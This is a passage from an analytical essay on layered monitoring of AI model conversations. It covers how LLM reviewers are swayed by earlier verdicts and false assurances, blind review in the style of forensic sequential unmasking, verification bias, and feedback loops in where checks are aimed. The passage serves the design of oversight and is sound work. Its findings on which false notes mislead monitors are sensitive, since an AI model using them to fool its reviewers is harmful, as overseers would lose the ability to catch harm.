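A specific claim works better than a bare verdict, at least when the claim is an alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes about individual lines of code, some of them false. When a note wrongly said that a safety check was missing, DeepSeek's chat model usually looked for the check and found it. It cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given these false alarms, compared with 67% when given true notes about the same lines. When a note wrongly said that a check was present, the model tended to accept this and move on, and it found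 64% of the real flaws instead of 75%. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations tested, while false assurances lowered some models' accuracy by up to 19 points.

The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of them, compared with 79% of false alarms. For monitoring, this suggests that telling a reviewer "the first check cleared this" may be more dangerous than passing on a specific alarm. An auditor looking for what the first check missed should certainly not be told that the exchange passed.

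Newer and larger models may be less influenced by earlier verdicts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on borderline refund and warranty requests, showing them three very similar past cases before each decision. Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised approvals by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. The recorded decisions were about other cases, so a flag on the same item might still sway those two models.

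The past cases still influenced the models even without the decisions attached. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading about cases that clearly deserved approval than after reading about cases that clearly deserved denial, probably because the current request looked weak by comparison. Showing a reviewer a user's worst earlier exchanges could therefore accidentally lower suspicion by making a borderline new one seem mild.

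Telling the model to disregard the earlier result is an unreliable remedy. A warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the shift in scores on the text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that shift larger. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect only from 39 points to 29. Liu and Gao found an instruction that raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on their first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was only 7 points and no longer statistically significant.

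### The case for telling the reviewer

A flag is evidence, so there is a reasonable argument for telling the reviewer about it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent view in forensic science that context makes examiners more accurate. On the invented service, a reviewer who doesn't know about the flag lacks evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18.

Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection of harmless code should find nothing, so a model that used the earlier verdict sensibly would not raise more false alarms. But even an ideal reviewer who trusted the flag would accept weaker evidence from the text, as the cost-based rule recommends, and so would sometimes flag harmless code. In the experiment, however, the labels carried no information, because the same code got both. The models also tended to invent reasons. When a note about the author led GPT-5.2 to flag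 nine vulnerable pieces of code that it had previously passed, it identified the real flaw in only two.

A better objection is that nobody knows how much weight the reviewer gave the flag. If the reviewer reports 8 out of 10, the operator cannot tell whether the text alone deserved an 8 or whether it deserved a 5 and the flag added the rest, so the operator has no sound way to combine that score with the first one. Small shifts like this can matter a lot. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* discusses a model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

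The argument for giving reviewers context is much stronger for facts that help them understand the exchange. A reviewer of an agent that copied passwords needs to know whether an engineer had asked for the copying. In a run of several hundred steps, the reviewer may also need to know where to start. The operator can supply the request and the step number while withholding the first check's score. Pointing to a step hints that something there looked odd, but Liu and Gao's results suggest that a specific pointer is fairly safe if the reviewer can check it.

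### Judging blind and combining afterwards

Forensic laboratories have a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence before learning about the suspect. Itiel Dror, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments on forensic bias, describes it in *Biased and Biasing* (2025). The FBI moved towards this order partly because it had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. An official inquiry found circular reasoning in the case.

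An expanded version also covers information that the examiner does need. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. For example, a handwriting examiner studies the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

An operator could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. The reviewer receives the exchange and the facts needed to understand it, without the first check's result, and records a score.
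2. The reviewer then learns what the first check flagged and may add a second score. The operator keeps both, and asks what in the exchange justifies any change.
3. A formula combines the first check's score with the reviewer's blind score.

Hiding the first flag removes only the dependence that comes from knowing about it, so the formula still has to allow for other errors that the checks share. When both checks flag an exchange, the chance of harm is 63% if they are independent. In the worst case for correlated false alarms, the second check flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that the first check flagged and 20% of the harmless ones. The second flag's likelihood ratio is then 4.75 instead of 95, and the chance of harm is 8%. That is still above the 4.8% needed for refusal in the running example, but an 8% chance would be poor grounds for closing an account.

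Anthropic's probe cascade already works roughly this way. A fixed formula combines its two scores, so the operator controls how much the first result counts and can change the weights if new data show that the two checks share more errors than expected.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. Liu and Gao had a model judge the code first and then reconsider with the notes. This was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, with a gain of 5 points. However, it did little against false assurances, and they did not repeat it on their final test set. Checking each note in a separate call and showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better against false assurances. It raised DeepSeek's detection of real flaws from 54% to 66% on new functions, but the gain for a second model was half as large and could have been chance.

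Blind review is harder to arrange for people than for language models. If reviewers receive only flagged exchanges, they know about the flag even if no one mentions it. The operator can mix in exchanges that the first check cleared, but adding one for every ten flagged would still leave a 91% chance that any given exchange was flagged. An equal mix would hide the flag much better but double the reviewers' work. A language model can judge each exchange in a separate call, and the prompt need not reveal why the operator chose that exchange.

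## How extra scrutiny distorts the record

Adding cleared exchanges to the reviewers' queue hides which exchanges the first check flagged and also reveals harm that it missed. If an operator looks only where earlier checks have found something, the resulting record reflects where they looked as much as what users did. The operator may then use that record to set thresholds, train new checks and decide whom to watch.

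### Misses that nobody looks for

Suppose the operator of the invented service investigates all 50,850 flagged exchanges, correctly determines whether each one is harmful, and never examines the rest. The operator finds 900 harmful exchanges. The first check flagged all of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it is actually 90% because the unexamined traffic contains another 100 harmful exchanges. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It barely affects the estimated false positive rate, since the operator can assume that nearly all the unexamined exchanges are harmless and still get 5%.

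*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some of them then have a biopsy.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of those with normal scans had one, so the five cancers found there stand for about 50. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the correction in 1983, which is to divide each count by the share of that group examined:

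corrected sensitivity = (harm found among flagged ÷ share examined) / (harm found among flagged ÷ share examined + harm found among cleared ÷ share examined)

This gives 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises the scan's specificity from 58% to 91%, so the scan misses many cases but gives few false alarms, the opposite of how it looked before the correction.

The formula assumes that only the test result affects what gets examined. An operator who examines cleared exchanges only after complaints would badly violate this assumption. If 1,000 such exchanges included ten harmful ones, the formula would give an estimate of about 9,500 misses when the true number is 100.

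Another error arises when an operator investigates flagged exchanges thoroughly but counts cleared ones as harmless if nobody complains. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positives than for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Medical researchers have often overlooked these problems. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112.

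### The value of a random sample

The obvious remedy, running the stronger check on a random 5% of cleared traffic, gives only a rough estimate of how many harms the first check missed. The sample would be about 47,500 exchanges and contain on average five of the 100 missed harms, though the number will usually vary by chance between one and ten. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 20 to 200 misses, so the first check's sensitivity could appear to be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

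The sample costs about 4.7 million units at 100 units a call, which nearly doubles the operator's existing spending of 5.1 million on the stronger check. The operator would have to check half of all cleared traffic to estimate the number of misses to within about 20. A 5% sample is much better at detecting a serious failure. If the first check missed 500 harmful exchanges instead of 100, the sample would contain about 25 of them and would almost never contain ten or fewer.

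These figures assume that someone can tell which sampled exchanges are harmful. As with the smaller sample of cleared exchanges described earlier, nearly all of the stronger check's flags would be false, here about 475 of 480. People would have to review every flag, because the operator can't just subtract the expected number of false alarms. The actual number varies by about 22 from sample to sample, far more than the five real misses.

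Estimates based on so few misses can change a lot with a single case. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people biopsied after a normal scan would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that reported 100% corrected sensitivity for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

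An operator can find more misses by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the 5% of cleared exchanges with the highest scores contain 60 of the 100 misses. The table shows four ways to use the same number of calls, assuming reviewers correctly identify any harm in the sampled exchanges. The typical error is one standard deviation.

| Share of near-threshold exchanges checked | Share of the rest checked | Missed harms found | Typical error in the estimate of 100 misses |
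|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 44 |
| 22% | 4.1% | 15 | 34 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 31 | 39 |
| 100% | 0% | 60 | Always 40 too low |

Moderate weighting finds more harm and improves the estimate. Heavier weighting finds even more harm but makes the estimate worse, because each miss found far below the threshold then has to represent many others. If the operator sampled nothing that far below the threshold, it would never learn about the other 40 misses.

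In a simulation by Cronin and Vickers, concentrating examinations on patients with high test scores made the corrected estimate of the test's accuracy less precise. They created 5,000 patients and a test with an AUROC of 0.75, then examined 10% of the patients. When the chance of examination rose steeply with the test score, the corrected AUROC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86. Spreading the same number of examinations more evenly narrowed the range to between 0.68 and 0.82. Examining 60% of patients, but almost none with low scores, was no better than examining 10% with the steep weighting.

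### When the record decides where to look

Suppose two users each have 1,000 conversations with the model and misuse it in 20 of them. The operator examines 10% of the first user's conversations. The second user happened to trigger an early flag, so the operator examines 20% of theirs. On average, the record will show two violations for the first user and four for the second.

Correcting for each user's volume doesn't help, because both sent the same number of conversations. The operator has to divide by the number of conversations examined, which gives 2% for both. That correction also fails if closer scrutiny comes with a lower threshold. For the harmless heavy user described earlier, the loose setting raised the rate of double flags fivefold, so the record would make the same conduct look five times as bad.

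The distortion can then sustain itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The officer chooses by drawing a ball from an urn that holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood, and then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime on the visit, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

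If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the starting balls. The same model applies to an operator who assigns checks in proportion to past violations. If one user starts with one recorded violation and another starts with two, the second has a 75% chance of getting most of the checks in the long run, even though the two behave identically.

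Small real differences have an even stronger effect. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, whereas a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. The shift can be very slow. If there are ten balls of each colour at the start and we ignore chance, the second neighbourhood's share is only about 73% after a million recorded crimes. A rule that always sends the officer to the neighbourhood with more balls would concentrate all the patrols in one neighbourhood far sooner.

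Ensign and colleagues correct the model by discarding a share of the crimes found in each neighbourhood equal to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the correction discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. Survey statisticians get the same result by keeping every crime found and dividing each count by the probability of a visit. In simulations with figures from two areas of Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn model ended up sending every patrol to one area, while the corrected version sent that area close to its proper share of 57%.

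Reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If these reports make up half the evidence and accurately reflect crime, the model's formula assigns 53.6% of patrols to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate, close to the correct 52.4%. An AI company gets most of its evidence from its own checks, so reports from victims and outside investigators are especially valuable.

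### The dispute over predictive policing

Kristian Lum and William Isaac produced the best-known evidence of such a loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Oakland's drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as elsewhere, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac applied an algorithm published by PredPol to police records and found that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it assigned a growing probability to most crime being in those places.

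Critics of Lum and Isaac's analysis objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum and Isaac replied that their data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that they chose drug crime because surveys offered an independent comparison. Crime reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which algorithms predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

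A more serious challenge came from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Arrests roughly doubled in the areas the algorithm chose, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

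The trial is good evidence that this algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. It can't show whether both were biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't test for a loop that builds up over years, since the two methods alternated from day to day. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders conducted the Los Angeles research, and that the Oakland study did not use predictions the company had made.

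Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, also created a feedback loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to more patrols in White neighbourhoods. Replacing an algorithm with a simpler rule therefore does not remove the loop, and which group gets too much scrutiny depends on the local record.

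Most of this evidence still comes from models. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) calls for studies that follow each round of recommendations, people's responses and retraining. An operator could collect those data. *Beyond Ads* (2021), which discusses environmental inspections, suggests a practical test of looking for a facility that pollutes more than another but loses inspections to it. An operator could use random checks to look for the same pattern among users.

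### Real cases that did not need finding

More scrutiny can also uncover real cases that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis differs from the false alarms that accumulate over years of mammograms because the patient has the disease. Similarly, closer monitoring can turn up technical breaches of a usage policy that would have hurt nobody.

The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea, where cheap ultrasound scans became common. *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer* reports that the diagnosis rate was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993. In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) report that the rate rose from 46.6 per 100,000 adults in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 after doctors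 publicly criticised the screening. Mortality stayed at about one per 100,000 throughout.

Differences by income also suggest overdiagnosis:

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in the previous two years (2012–14) | 12.0% | 26.1% |
| New diagnoses per 100,000 (2012) | 84.8 | 148.3 |
| Deaths per 100,000 per year (2011–15) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Better treatment could explain why richer people had lower mortality, but not why they had more diagnoses. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, they had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths. About 93% of people diagnosed with thyroid cancer had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean patients in which 11% developed an underactive parathyroid gland after surgery and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis.

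In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) worry that doctors have since become too cautious about diagnosis and may now be overlooking dangerous cancers. Among 434,228 patients, the death rate from thyroid cancer fell to 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

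*Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (Jung, Park and Kang, 2025) replies that this figure is a case-fatality rate, the death rate among diagnosed patients, which rises automatically when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours. New cases fell from 44,798 in 2012 to 29,070 in 2018, while deaths barely changed, from 376 to 372. Age-adjusted mortality in the whole population fell from 1.06 to 0.80 per 100,000. Patients diagnosed later also had shorter follow-up, which gives more weight to the dangerous first year after diagnosis.

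The reply is persuasive about mortality, but its explanation is less convincing. The share of cancers that had spread beyond the thyroid was 53.5% in 2012 and 52.8% in 2018, so the mix of patients did not clearly shift towards advanced stages. But stage is a crude measure, and the patients could have differed in other ways.

An operator can make the same mistake with the share of flagged accounts that prove dangerous. If the operator lowers the threshold for flagging and finds many trivial breaches, that share falls even if users behave as before. Raising the threshold again makes users seem more dangerous. Harm measured outside the monitoring system, such as confirmed fraud losses, is a better guide to whether the extra scrutiny is preventing anything.

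### Reviewers with too many alarms

Closer scrutiny also affects the people who produce the record. If they start to dismiss flags carelessly, they record real harm as a false alarm. Hospitals have long worried about this. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that more than 90% of monitor alarms in children's intensive care are irrelevant to the patient's safety, and that people in laboratory experiments quickly learn to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly.

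HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes an observational study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in which response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others, so they were not ignoring alarms indiscriminately. The researchers suspected that long-term exposure to useless alarms matters more than a recent burst of them. Because the study was observational, it cannot easily separate either effect from ordinary tiredness.

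*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the false alarm rate affects people's judgments of security alerts. Volunteers, many of them students, judged 50 simulated alerts about suspicious logins. They were randomly assigned to a group in which half of the alerts were false or one in which 86% were. The analysis covered 51 people.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
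|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base rate, not poor judgement, explains nearly all of the drop in the second row. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real attacks and about 28% of false alarms. At those rates, about 31% of the second group's escalations would be real attacks, close to that group's median of 33%. The clearer effect is that the second group took 40% longer. Taking longer is the opposite of careless dismissal, but it means a team gets through fewer cases.

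The experiment provides weak evidence about missed attacks because the second group saw only seven real ones and each session lasted about an hour. The paper also cites research on phishing emails that found a loss of sensitivity only when 99% of alarms were false. On the invented service, 98% of the first check's flags are false, so reviewers who received them directly would face nearly that rate. If the stronger check filters the flags first and its errors are independent, only 37% of those reaching reviewers are false.

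### Records that an operator can correct

To undo these distortions, an operator has to log each check, including those that find nothing. The log should give the reason for the check, the exchange's probability of selection, the threshold and the result. Without that probability, nobody can later tell whether a user has many recorded violations because of their conduct or because the operator checked them more often.

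Training a new check requires the same information. If the operator examines every flagged exchange and a random 5% of the rest, about 0.92% of the examined exchanges are harmful, nine times the true rate of 0.1%. Counting each randomly sampled exchange 20 times restores the correct rate on average, but it also gives the five or so harmful exchanges in the sample so much weight that a few wrong labels among them could noticeably change the check.

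Weighting cannot correct for a group that the operator never samples. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this problem in an AI system that learns only from the actions it allows. If the system wrongly gives a kind of action a low score, it suppresses those actions and gets no outcomes that could correct the score. The paper's remedy is to audit suppressed actions at a known rate that does not depend on their scores. An operator can still sample more heavily near the threshold, as long as a fixed minimum rate applies everywhere.

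Random checks are easier to justify in monitoring than in some other fields, because an operator can check a cleared exchange without changing what the user receives. A bank must lend money to an applicant it would otherwise reject to learn whether they would repay it, and *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits such experiments because of their cost.

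But random checks intrude on people whom nobody suspects. In the 5% sample, all but about five of the 47,500 exchanges are harmless. If the stronger check runs automatically, people need to read only the 480 or so exchanges it flags. To find harm that both checks miss, they would also have to read some of the exchanges that neither flagged. The operator can remove names before anyone reads the exchanges and leave the selection out of the user's record, since being chosen at random is no evidence against anyone.
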